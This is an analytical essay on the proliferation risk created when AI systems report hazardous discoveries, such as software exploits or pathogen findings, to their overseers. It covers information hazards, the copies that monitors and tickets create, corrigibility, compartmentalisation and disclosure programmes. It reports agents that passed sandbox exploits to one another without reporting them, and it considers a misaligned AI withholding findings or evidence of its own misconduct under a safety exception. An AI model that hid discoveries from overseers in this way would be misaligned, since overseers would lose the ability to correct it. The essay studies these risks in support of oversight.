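# Proliferation risk when AI systems report hazardous discoveries to overseers

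## Why a warning about dangerous knowledge can spread it

AI systems now look for security flaws in software and help run scientific research, and some of what they find could help someone do serious harm. Their overseers have good reason to want to know about these findings, because they may have to fix something, stop the system, or work out what else it can do. But reporting a finding means writing it down and sending it somewhere, and then a thief could steal it or a careless colleague could leak it. Security researchers and biologists argued about this problem long before AI. AI makes it more pressing because it produces findings faster than people do and its developers record much of its work.

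Two cases illustrate the problem. In the software case, an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a code editor) is checking widely used software and finds a previously unknown exploit, which is a working way to break in. In the pathogen case, an AI research system finds a way to make a pathogen more dangerous.

The software case has a close real counterpart in PHP, a programming language that powers up to 70% of the world's websites, according to CBS News in *What to know about the PHP bug* (2026). Researchers used an OpenAI model to identify a serious weakness in it. On October 21, 2026, the PHP project released fixes for two critical flaws that, under the right conditions, let an attacker with no login run code on servers that use PHP, according to the PHP Foundation in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). One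 of the two bugs dated back to a security audit in 2024, Greig reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026). The volunteers and developers responsible knew of no way to run code through it, disagreed about how to fix it, and stopped and restarted work over months. The bug received serious attention only in August 2026, after an outside review by AI companies. For that bug at least, the review changed how seriously people took a problem they already knew about.

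The pathogen case is hypothetical, but its components exist. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, uses "AI Scientist" for a system that forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, interprets the results and revises its hypotheses, with some degree of autonomy. King sees a distinctive danger in the possibility that one automated system could combine knowledge, planning, purchasing and physical execution. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, similarly describes an agent that can search the literature, design laboratory protocols and order reagents as dual-use (fit for harm as well as good) "by construction". The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons.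 This does not mean that testing showed the models could provide such help, and King notes that the same report stresses the practical barriers to making a weapon that works.

### Overseers, discoveries and corrigibility

An *overseer* is a person or body entitled to inspect, correct or stop an AI system, such as a member of the developer's staff or a regulator. A *hazardous discovery* is a finding, new to the people concerned, that would help someone cause serious harm. For example, if software maintainers have had a bug on file for two years but know of no way to exploit it, a method for exploiting it is a hazardous discovery when someone shows it to them, even though they already knew about the bug.

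*Proliferation* is the spread of dangerous knowledge to more people, organisations or machines. The term is familiar from nuclear weapons, where it mostly concerns states. The definition here includes machines because an AI model that has learned a dangerous technique may explain it to anyone who prompts it in the right way.

*Corrigibility* is an AI's disposition to let its overseers understand, correct and stop it. Reporting is a large part of this, because people cannot correct what they do not know about. Silence therefore weakens oversight whatever the AI's motive, and overseers cannot tell an AI that withholds an exploit to protect the public from one that is keeping it for later use.

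### Data, ideas and attention

The usual vocabulary for dangerous truths comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an *information hazard* as the risk created when true information spreads, or could spread, and might then do harm or help someone to do it. The definition excludes false information, however harmful. Because it includes potential spread, a file that no outsider has opened is already a hazard if an outsider might open it. Bostrom sorts these hazards by the form in which the information travels, and three of the forms bear directly on reports.

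A *data hazard* is a risk that comes from specific data. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. In the software case, the data would be the exploit code itself, which a buyer could run without understanding it.

An *idea hazard* poses a risk even without technical detail. The idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs to work out the rest. Bostrom adds that merely demonstrating that something is possible can make others more likely to replicate it. Removing the technical details from a report may therefore not make it safe, because the report can still convey the idea.

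An *attention hazard* can arise even when the idea and the data are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and does not know which are most promising, so anything that narrows the search helps. In Bostrom's example, defence planners concentrate their public discussion on viral attacks, and an adversary may conclude that viral weapons are more promising than explosives or chemicals. The adversary learns more from such discussion when the defenders are good at identifying their own worst weakness.

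A severity rating is a conclusion of just this kind. The day before the PHP release, the PHP security team announced that fixes for two critical flaws, both with a severity score of 9.2 out of 10, would arrive at 14:00 UTC. As Redmond noted in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (2026), the team did not share what the flaws were or which versions of PHP they affected. The notice contained no data and hardly an idea. It did let every reader, attackers included, know that PHP held something worth hunting for. The team presumably thought this a fair price for giving administrators a day to prepare, and it reserved the right to release earlier if details became public. (They did begin to leak a day ahead of schedule, as Poireault reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (2026).)

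An adversary who notices an attempt to conceal information may infer that it is valuable, so saying nothing does not always avoid the problem. Bostrom also describes a "knowing-too-much hazard", in which possessing information makes the holder a target. Overseers face this hazard because an office that receives every dangerous finding from a leading AI developer is an obvious target for theft, even when it has received nothing recently.

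None of this shows that overseers should be told less. Bostrom catalogued ways knowledge can do harm, but explicitly left open how common those harms are and how they compare with the benefits. People who have tried to weigh the harms against the benefits disagree. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes one position as the concern that AI scientists that generate knowledge quickly could make the spread of dangerous information irreversible. It also reports the reply from proponents of open access, who argue that restriction concentrates power and that wide access may speed up the search for countermeasures.

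### The copies that reporting makes

When an AI reports a hazardous finding to a responsible person, copies of the finding remain at each place it passes through, and the first are made before the report is sent.

In the software case, the agent writes out its reasoning, issues commands and reads the results as text. By the time it has a working exploit, the exploit is in the transcript, which the developer will usually have stored on a server. A research system may leave an even fuller record. King wants the scientific record to preserve prompts, retrieved information, intermediate hypotheses, model outputs and rejected alternatives, and wants institutions to keep tamper-resistant logs as well. The reasons are sound, since other scientists need to know what the machine contributed and investigators need to reconstruct accidents. In the pathogen case, though, the same practices would preserve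 the dead ends along with the result, which would save time for anyone trying to repeat the work. King recognises the general problem and favours proportionate controls on the release of exceptionally dangerous procedures, but a stored record can be stolen even if it is never released.

Developers can run an automated monitor, often another AI model, over an agent's transcripts to flag problems. The monitor has to process a hazardous finding to flag it, and a useful alert tends to quote the passage that triggered it. This puts a second copy of the finding in a different system, often one that a different group of people can access.

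At this point nobody has decided to report the discovery and no human has read about it, yet at least two copies exist, and more if the servers have backups. If the AI says nothing, it avoids making more copies, but the existing ones remain and its overseers don't know there is anything to protect.

If the alert or the agent's own message goes forward, a human reviewer reads it. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), a programme to find and fix flaws in open-source software, security engineers review what the models find. This can take many people. Trail of Bits, the security firm running the programme with OpenAI, cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers, and the first week produced hundreds of bugs (*Introducing Patch the Planet*, 2026). On the PHP security team, a small group of volunteers and paid developers, a member reads each report and tries to reproduce it before the team gives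 a verdict, as Daubois explained in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026). There is no good substitute for this step, because many plausible reports are wrong. But a successful reproduction turns a description into something that runs on the reviewer's machine, which in Bostrom's terms turns an idea hazard into a data hazard.

The reviewer then opens a ticket, an entry in the database that a team uses to track its work, with a title, a severity, a name and probably an attachment. Everyone with access to that part of the database can see the ticket, and the software may email some of them automatically. Next, someone sends a message to managers. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a government-led effort to build artificial general intelligence, proposes requiring technical teams to report specified dangerous capabilities to the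 project's leaders and adding an emergency channel modelled on existing channels for urgent intelligence. Leaders need to know that such a capability exists, but they seldom need the exploit. They may receive it anyway, because forwarding a whole thread takes less effort than writing a summary that leaves out the hazardous details.

All of these messages end up in archives, where they can remain after they are no longer needed. They could also end up in training data. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) warns that later systems may be trained on AI-generated knowledge, and calls for monitoring of where training data comes from. If a transcript or ticket were included, the next model might be able to reproduce the finding for a user who got past its safeguards, and an administrator could not delete it from the model like a file. Whether this happens depends on how well the developer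 filters its data. The possibility is worth guarding against, though there is no evidence here that it has occurred.

Some invented numbers show how the risk grows with the number of copies. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of escaping before a fix is ready, independently of the others. With *n* copies, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The three copies that might exist before any report (transcript, monitor's alert, backup) give about 3%. Adding the reviewer, the ticket, the managers' message and the archive raises this to about 7%. If the ticket and the emails reach forty people and systems, it is about 33%. Real copies are neither independent nor equally exposed, since one stolen administrator's password can open several at once and an encrypted log is much safer than a laptop. Even so, the example shows that the risk of a careful report should be compared with a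 baseline of 3%, not zero, and that the number of people and systems that receive the report matters far more than the decision to make one.

An attacker could also use the chain deliberately. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on security incidents that involve AI agents, describes someone who attacks a system that must report incidents, purely to make the resulting report disclose confidential information. As a remedy, the paper points towards separating the evidence that an organisation logs to reconstruct an incident from the information that it discloses in a report. It treats how much evidence to report, and in how much detail, as an open research question.

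### Whether, to whom, and in how much detail

Much of the disagreement about hazardous discoveries starts from the question of whether an AI should report what it found. That question involves three decisions, which are whether to send a report, who receives it, and how much detail it contains. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) treats choosing who may receive sensitive details as a separate job for maintainers, alongside the technical work of determining whether a defect is exploitable.

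The PHP episode shows how much the answers can differ. On October 20 the security team had the technical details. Laravel, which makes a popular toolkit for PHP programmers and also runs hosting services, was working directly with the PHP Foundation to get the patched versions onto its servers quickly. The public had only a severity score and an hour. A *partial report* states a discovery's existence, kind and severity but withholds the usable detail. The public notice was a very thin version of one, since it also left out the kind.

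A warning can include more or less detail, and someone has to be accountable for deciding how much. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a four-level "disclosure ladder" for safety research and a procedure for adjudicating claims that something is too hazardous to share. The proposal is meant for human researchers and their papers, but an AI's reports need such a procedure too, because if whoever holds the information alone decides what to withhold, no one else can tell whether they are being cautious or hiding something.

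Whether to report a dangerous discovery and how much detail to include are separate decisions, and confusing them leads to bad arguments in both directions. Even if exploit code doesn't belong in a ticket, the AI may still have been right to report the problem. And overseers may need to know about every dangerous capability without each of them needing instructions for reproducing it.

There are four views on how an AI should report a hazardous discovery. Supporters of full reporting want the AI to tell its overseers everything it has found, at once and in usable detail, because people cannot reliably correct a system that decides for itself what they may know. Supporters of *need-to-know*, the rule that people receive only the secrets their task requires, also want a report, but through a *restricted channel* that records access and is open only to a small, vetted group. Within that group,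 only those who must act on the dangerous detail would receive it. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the full details go privately to whoever can fix the flaw, who keeps them secret under an *embargo* until a fix exists or a deadline passes, when the public is told. Advocates of early publication would tell everyone soon, because *rediscovery*, someone else finding the same thing independently, is likely enough that a long silence mainly keeps defenders uninformed.

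## The case for telling overseers everything

Supporters of full reporting think an AI should never decide what its overseers may know. They want it to hide nothing, but they don't expect anyone to read every line it writes, so they also want it to point out whatever matters. By this standard, an exploit left unflagged in a very long transcript has not been reported.

The view draws on research into corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2015) sets four conditions for a corrigible system. It should tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off. It should not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least tell the programmers about them. It should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even while it modifies itself or builds other systems.

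The condition about broken safety measures directly covers some hazardous discoveries. Suppose an agent finds an exploit for its sandbox, the isolated computer on which its developer runs it. The exploit is dangerous to write down, but if the agent keeps quiet for that reason, the developer will go on trusting a sandbox that isn't secure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents the company was testing in July 2026 passed exploits to one another without reporting them, and how the company found out through its own security alerts.

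An AI system that is willing to be switched off may still not report problems to its overseers. Soares and colleagues examined an agent that maximises a score plus a correction term, chosen so that the agent expects the same total whether or not someone presses its off switch. The agent has no reason to stop anyone pressing the switch, but it also has no reason to mention that the switch is broken, because it gains nothing from a working one. Its designers would have to require reporting separately.

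Paul Christiano's essay, also called *Corrigibility* (2017), gives more weight to keeping people informed. Christiano wanted AI systems that help their users find out whether they built the right AI, correct any mistakes they made, stay informed about what the AI is doing and avoid unpleasant surprises. The essay also argues that a roughly corrigible AI can become more corrigible, because it helps people notice and fix its faults, which brings the next version closer to what they wanted. People can only fix the faults they know about, so if the AI withholds whatever it considers too dangerous, its mistakes about what is dangerous are the least likely to get fixed.

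Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the idea furthest. In *0. CAST*, the overview of an essay series, he argues that corrigibility should be an AI's single target rather than one desirable property among many. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes models whose overriding objective is to empower designated humans to guide, correct and control them. The summary published with Robert Wiblin's interview of Harms, recorded in October 2025, includes "proactively reporting things that might be going wrong" in its definition of corrigibility. The reason it gives for a single target is that any other goal can give the AI a motive to resist its overseers.

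An AI that independently cared about preventing the spread of dangerous knowledge would have a reason to keep secrets from its overseers whenever it thought the secrets might leak, even if everything else about its training had gone well.

### Why danger makes a bad exception

One argument against letting an AI keep dangerous secrets is that overseers can't correct problems they don't know about. If an agent finds a way into a hospital's records system and tells nobody, its overseers can't warn the hospital. They also can't judge whether the agent should keep access to the tools it used, or whether they underestimated its abilities.

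Even a narrow exception for findings too dangerous to report at all would be open to abuse, because overseers could not check whether a finding qualified without seeing it. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could use the exception to withhold anything, including evidence of its own misconduct.

Of course, a misaligned AI could also break a rule that has no exceptions. The advantage of the strict rule is that a concealed finding, once somebody comes across it, is strong evidence that something is wrong. Some invented numbers show how much an exception would weaken that evidence. Suppose that one AI system in a hundred is misaligned and that misaligned systems hide half of their hazardous discoveries. Under the strict rule, sound systems hide one in a thousand by mistake. If investigators are equally likely to catch either kind of system, the chance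 that a system caught hiding something is misaligned is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%.

Now suppose that the developer allows an exception for danger, and that sound systems use it for a fifth of their hazardous discoveries. The 0.001 becomes 0.2, and the answer falls to about 2.5%. Investigators who find a hidden exploit under the strict rule would probably shut the system down. With the exception in place they would probably accept its explanation, and usually they would be right to. (A partial report softens the problem, because overseers at least learn that something is missing, but then they need a way to audit the missing part.)

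The last step, which seems the hardest to escape, is that an AI's judgement of danger is itself among the things people are supposed to oversee. An AI may overrate a finding that any specialist would recognise from a textbook, or underrate one that looks like a minor bug. Such errors don't require bad intentions. In the PHP case, the human maintainers had a serious flaw on file and didn't know how serious it was. Overseers can measure how well an AI judges danger only by comparing its judgements with the discoveries. If it withholds the findings it rates most dangerous, they can't check its judgement in the cases that matter most.

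This applies to a well-meaning AI as much as to a hostile one. It would also apply to an AI with better judgement than any human, since the overseers could not know that its judgement was better. This does not mean that every overseer needs every detail.

### When any one party can release the secret

An AI that finds something dangerous could also make the opposite mistake and tell too many people. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this mistake becomes likely when several well-meaning parties can each act alone. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

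When any member of a group can release a discovery alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, however cautious the others are. If each of *n* independent parties has a probability *p* of wrongly judging release safe, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With five parties and a 10% chance of error each, that is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

The paper recommends that each party give weight to what the others think, for example by discussing the decision or accepting a vote. If the same five parties release only when at least three agree, the chance of a wrong release drops to just under 1%. An AI follows this advice when it reports its discovery to its overseers and lets them decide whether to tell anyone else.

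Developers run many copies of the same model at once, but the curse is weaker for these copies than their number might suggest, because they have the same training and so tend to share the same mistakes. If a thousand copies each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly releasing a secret, the chance that at least one would do so would be 63%. Copies of one model are only partly independent, since they work on different tasks and their outputs involve some randomness. The table shows results for five copies with a 10% error rate each. In the middle row, all five reach one shared verdict half of the time and judge independently the other half.

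| How the copies err | At least one wrongly favours release | A majority wrongly favours release |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 41% | 0.9% |
| Half the time together | 25% | 5% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% |

Shared errors make the unilateralist's curse milder, since five copies that always agree are no more likely to make a mistake than one. But they also make voting less useful as a safeguard. A majority vote among five independent parties cuts the risk of a mistake from 10% to 0.9%, but voting doesn't reduce the risk at all if the parties are copies that always agree. A developer who asks four more copies for a second opinion may therefore learn nothing new.

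So the check has to come from someone who makes different mistakes, which for now mostly means people. This is a better argument for full reporting than the 41% figure. Suppose the AI and a human reviewer each wrongly favour release 10% of the time, independently, and release requires both to agree. The risk of a wrongful release is then 1%. If the reviewer sees only the AI's summary, an error in the AI's understanding will probably carry over into the summary and the reviewer's decision, moving the risk back towards 10%. Access to the original material keeps the reviewer's judgement independent.

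The curse also strengthens the case against telling many people. Each extra recipient has another copy that could leak, and might also decide in good faith to pass it on.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, covers whom a model should answer to and what it should do with dangerous information. The newest version is dated October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the document and sets the boundaries, developers (customers who build products on OpenAI's models) direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. When instructions don't cover a situation, OpenAI wants models to use good judgement "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight" (OpenAI,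 *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged in the new text. Mowshowitz welcomed a new section under which models must actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, and make their actions legible. They should also flag evidence of misalignment or compromised oversight, and any disagreement with their overseers' decisions. Mowshowitz quotes a passage that warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The passage extends the same approach to instructions from OpenAI itself. An AI that hid an exploit because it decided its overseers would be better off not knowing would be doing roughly what the passage warns against.

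OpenAI had already given a reason for this in March. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. Models should follow the chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case. A model that kept secrets from OpenAI to protect the public would be pursuing that goal autonomously.

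The Spec's rules on information hazards give less support to the case for full reporting. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models not to provide detailed, actionable steps for activities that could harm people or property or lead to large-scale harm. The rule is at "root" level, so no system message, developer or user can override it. The only exception is for transforming material the user has supplied, such as translating it. The December 2025 and August 2026 entries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the rule.

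Read literally, that rule would stop an agent from writing up a new exploit for a security reviewer. Under the same version, a model should default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. If a duty to inform overseers were also a root-level principle, it would conflict with the rule, and the model would default to not reporting the exploit.

OpenAI almost certainly did not intend this. Its Patch the Planet programme depends on models that describe security flaws to engineers, and the examples attached to the rule involve ordinary users asking about bombs and pathogens. Still, a model that applied the rule too literally could withhold a discovery from its overseers while following its instructions, and a misaligned model could use the rule as an excuse to do so. An explicit exemption for reports to authorised overseers would fix this, provided the model could reliably identify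 them.

### Hundreds of overseers, some of them untrustworthy

At a large developer, "the overseer" can mean hundreds of people, whose interests may differ. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on the ways AI agents fail, notes that the developer, the organisation deploying an agent, its operator and its end user may all have a claim on what the agent does. It treats whose interests come first as partly a governance choice, which engineering alone can't settle.

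Supporters of full reporting can concede most of this. Their argument rules out filtering by the AI but leaves humans free to filter for one another. A company can decide that exploits go to one team and pathogens to another, and an AI that follows this instruction hides nothing from anyone entitled to know. OpenAI already restricts access in this way. In the 2025 version of its Model Spec, it keeps its models' hidden reasoning from users and developers, except potentially in summary, though its own staff can study it.

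The harder objection is that an overseer may misuse what it learns. An employee could sell an exploit, or a government office could keep it for spying instead of having the flaw fixed. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. By this definition, a corrigible AI could refuse to help an overseer attack a hospital, as long as it refused openly.

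The distinction helps less with hazardous discoveries than with most requests, because disclosing the information is itself a form of help. A corrupt overseer who has received a working exploit may need nothing more from the AI. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls it an unsolved problem to design agents that accept legitimate correction and still resist misuse. Harms's proposal does not solve it, because an AI with corrigibility as its only goal would have no moral values of its own that could lead it to resist a bad overseer. According to the summary of Wiblin's interview, Harms accepts that the plan is "extremely dangerous" and would prefer to slow AI development. At the time of that interview, essentially nobody had tested the idea in training runs or benchmarks.

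Supporters' best reply is to compare full reporting with the alternative. If the AI may withhold findings from overseers it distrusts, someone has to oversee its judgement of whom to trust, which raises the same argument as its judgements of danger. People who misuse secrets at least face colleagues, access logs and courts. The AI also could not simply take its concerns to outsiders under the 2025 Spec, because OpenAI rules out autonomous whistleblowing there and relies on automated monitoring followed by human review. This reply is fairly convincing where those checks work. Where the whole organisation is corrupt, full reporting gives it dangerous knowledge to misuse, and supporters have to accept that drawback.

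Both objections weaken if the AI gives the full detail to a single vetted person with the authority to stop it. The AI then may not hide any category of finding from everyone, so a misaligned AI has no exception to exploit. Someone whose errors differ from the AI's also sees the original material, and there are far fewer chances for a leak than if the AI reported to hundreds of people.

Showing a finding to one overseer satisfies only part of the argument. The other overseers still can't see it, and have to trust that their colleague understood it and acted on it. A single reader can be bribed, misled or overworked. Few people could judge both a software exploit and a change to a pathogen, so a real system would need several such readers and a rule for which findings go to whom. The developer would have to write that rule, because an AI free to choose its own reader could choose the one least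 likely to object.

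## The case for need-to-know reporting

If an AI reports everything it finds, its developer still has to choose who reads what. Governments have long had this problem with military secrets, and their usual answer is *compartmentalisation*, which means giving each person only the parts of the secret knowledge that their work requires. Supporters of need-to-know reporting would treat an AI's hazardous discoveries the same way. They agree that the AI should hold nothing back, but they think most overseers can do their jobs without the dangerous details, so sending them those details adds risk without any benefit.

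### How compartments work

Someone who wants to read a secret needs a *clearance*, an official judgement, usually made after a background check, that they can be trusted with secrets of a given grade. They must also need the secret for the task they are working on. At an AI developer, an engineer who fixes browser flaws would have no reason to open a file about a pathogen, however high their clearance.

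Each compartment has its own storage and member list, so a thief who steals one member's password gets into only one compartment. This works only if the compartments also have different administrators. Some organisations add two-person access, under which a file opens only when two authorised people act together. If one vetted person in a hundred would steal a secret given the chance, then in about one random pair in ten thousand, both people would be willing to steal it. The rule is much better at preventing copying than at preventing leaks from memory, because either person can later repeat whatever they understood.

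An access log records who opened each file and when. It may deter some thieves, though it won't stop a determined one, and after a leak it gives investigators a short list of people to question. The people it records must not be able to edit the log.

### Fuchs, Feynman and the "born secret" rule

General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security" in his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). His rule was that people should know everything they needed for their own job and nothing else. This limited what any one spy could give away, and Groves thought it also kept people's minds on their work. Tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, helped to enrich uranium without knowing what it was for.

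The rule did not stop Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the project with a British team and spied for the Soviet Union. In New York, Fuchs worked on one method of enriching uranium and passed on what he knew about it. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs, and by June 1945 he had given his courier a description of the plutonium bomb. He needed to know what he stole because his job was to work on the physics of that bomb. The failure was in his clearance, which the Americans granted on the word of the British. Los Alamos was also more open inside than most of the project, because its director, Robert Oppenheimer, had insisted that the scientists be free to talk to one another. Stricter rules there might have kept some details from the Soviets, but restricting a channel can't stop the people whose job is to read it from leaking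 what they learn.

Secrecy caused a different problem at Oak Ridge. *Los Alamos from Below*, a 1975 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman, describes how his colleague Emilio Segrè visited the plant and saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium solution, unaware that it could become dangerous. Some of the officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that water slows neutrons, so a much smaller amount of enriched uranium can start a chain reaction in solution. When Feynman inspected the plant, the storage was worse than Segrè had realised, because there were more boxes on the other side of the wall from the ones he had noticed. On Oppenheimer's instructions, Feynman told the officers that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless its staff knew how the material behaved, and the officers agreed within minutes.

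Feynman gave another example from Los Alamos, where young soldiers ran calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. After Feynman got permission to tell them what they were working on, they finished nine in three months. They also reorganised the work, so the explanation may not account for all of the speedup, but Feynman thought it motivated them to reorganise.

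After the war, Congress went further than Groves. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, rewritten in 1954, almost all information about designing atomic weapons or producing their nuclear material is restricted unless the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it first, and on its face the rule covers even someone who worked it out alone. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after another publication printed similar material, so the higher courts never settled whether the rule is compatible with free speech.

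A developer could apply a modest version of this rule to its own records. Whenever a monitor detected an exploit or a dangerous biological result, the software would lock the transcript and the alert before anyone had decided how serious the finding was. That would protect the copies that exist before any report, and the decision to lock would depend on the finding's subject, which is easier to judge than its danger. The categories would be hard to choose, however. If an agent's job is to look for security flaws, a broad category would lock nearly everything it wrote, and staff who can't get at their own work tend to find ways around the lock.

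### A report in five fields

Compartments need something to divide. In the software case, the AI could write its report in separate fields, which different people can open.

| Field | What it contains | Who reads it | What they decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | An agent has made a hazardous discovery, and when | The duty officer | Whether to pause the agent and lock its transcript |
| Category | A working exploit for server software | The head of the safety team | Which specialists to call |
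| Severity | Probably critical, not yet confirmed | Senior managers and a regulator | How urgently to act, and whether to restrict other copies of the model |
| Who is affected | The program and the versions with the flaw | A disclosure coordinator and the developer's own IT team | Which maintainers to contact, and whether the developer is at risk itself |
| Usable detail | The exploit code and how to run it | Two reviewers, then the maintainers | Whether the exploit works, and how to fix the flaw |

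The AI fills in all five fields, and the developer's rules determine who can open each one, so the AI gets no exception it could abuse. The first four fields make up a partial report.

Fewer people should see the fourth field, the name of the affected program, than the third, the severity rating, because the name is more sensitive. A thief who learns only that some program has a critical flaw has learned almost nothing, but one who also has the name knows where to look, as every reader of the PHP team's advance notice did.

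If only two reviewers and one maintainer receive the usable detail, there are six copies of it, including the three that already existed. With the same invented 1% risk per copy as before, this cuts the chance of an escape from about 33% to about 6%. The other readers may still leak the fields they receive, but an attacker would have to rediscover the exploit to use them.

The severity field is the weak point, since the managers who rely on it can't check it and an AI's ratings can be wrong. *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update from the AI company Anthropic on its programme for finding flaws in important software, covers 1,752 suspected flaws in open-source projects that the company's model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, confirmed 1,094 of them (62%) at that level. Another 493 were real but less serious, and 165 were not valid. A manager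 who read only the model's rating would have overestimated the severity of more than a third of these findings. The figures cover only flaws that the model rated highly, so they don't measure how many serious flaws it rated too low. A sensible rule would treat the severity field as provisional until a reviewer who has seen the detail confirms it, and would have reviewers open a random sample of the findings that the AI considers minor.

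The update was itself a kind of partial report, in which Anthropic published totals, severity ratings and a few examples, and promised much more detail once most users had the fixes.

### Letting people use a secret without giving it to them

Even the people who need the usable detail may not need their own copy. Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) describes a way to share AI systems in which the developer keeps the system and lets people interact with it at arm's length. They can use its safe capabilities, while the dangerous ones stay out of general reach. The developer has to restrict what users do and prevent them from modifying or reverse engineering the system to get around the restrictions. The main alternative, Shevlane explains in *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, is to open-source a model, which lets anyone download it.

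A similar arrangement could work for an exploit. A maintainer could upload a repaired version of a program to the AI developer's servers and learn whether the exploit still works, without seeing the exploit's code. Most maintainers would probably need more information to write the repair, but the many companies that only want to test their own systems might not.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes applying structured access to AI scientists. Researchers and other AI agents could reach a system doing sensitive research only through a monitored cloud service. The operator would admit trusted academic or government institutions, check users' identities and audit their interactions in detail. If a user showed dangerous intent, the operator would cut off access at once and trace the request to the people and institution responsible. Some biologists want similar controls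 on the most sensitive biological data. The paper treats computing power as the strongest basis for control, because algorithms and data are easy to copy while an autonomous AI scientist needs a lot of hardware.

This reasoning doesn't apply to the AI scientist's discoveries. A discovery may fit on one page, and once someone has learned it, revoking their access to the machine doesn't remove that knowledge. Structured access therefore protects a discovery only while users receive answers about it rather than the discovery itself.

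Anthropic already grades access to hacking skills in this way. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most security work, because the skills that help a team find and fix a flaw also help an attacker exploit it. Security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions at one of three levels. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the lowest level is open to individuals with government ID and has no default limit on users. The middle level, for organisations that test defences with authorised attacks, allows up to 75 users and requires background checks. The highest level, for work such as testing power grids and flight systems, allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Administrators count towards these limits, and an organisation that exceeds its limit loses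 access in every workspace until it complies.

The scheme has most of the parts of a compartment system, including a log of participants' data, which Anthropic normally requires them to let it retain so it can look for misuse. This log is also another store of sensitive material to defend, and thieves have broken into restricted stores before.

### How Project Glasswing changed its sharing rules

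Project Glasswing gave need-to-know reporting a public trial in 2026. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says the company's unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. From April 7, Anthropic let 11 partners, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations use the model for defence. Anthropic expected the partners to share information with one another as far as they could. For many of the flaws, it published only a *hash commitment*, a fingerprint of a secret document which can later be used to prove that the document was not changed.

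Findings stayed inside the programme and went to Anthropic, not to other defenders, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that Glasswing never had a specific non-disclosure agreement, but that the partners had asked for confidentiality and their contracts provided it. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reported that the partners wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them. That fear of being targeted is Bostrom's knowing-too-much hazard. Caution about details also made sense at launch, when more than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched, according to a letter from Rep. Latta's office.

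Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, objected that the secrecy left other organisations exposed. In a letter to Anthropic, which his office published with *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026), he gave the example of a large hospital or utility that uses Mythos and finds a flaw in software that smaller ones also run. He thought the larger organisation should be able to warn the smaller ones, especially since many would never get access to the model or could not afford to use it. Smaller banks had the same problem. According to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*, they depended on partners like JPMorganChase, the only bank among the named launch partners, to learn about flaws in the systems they shared.

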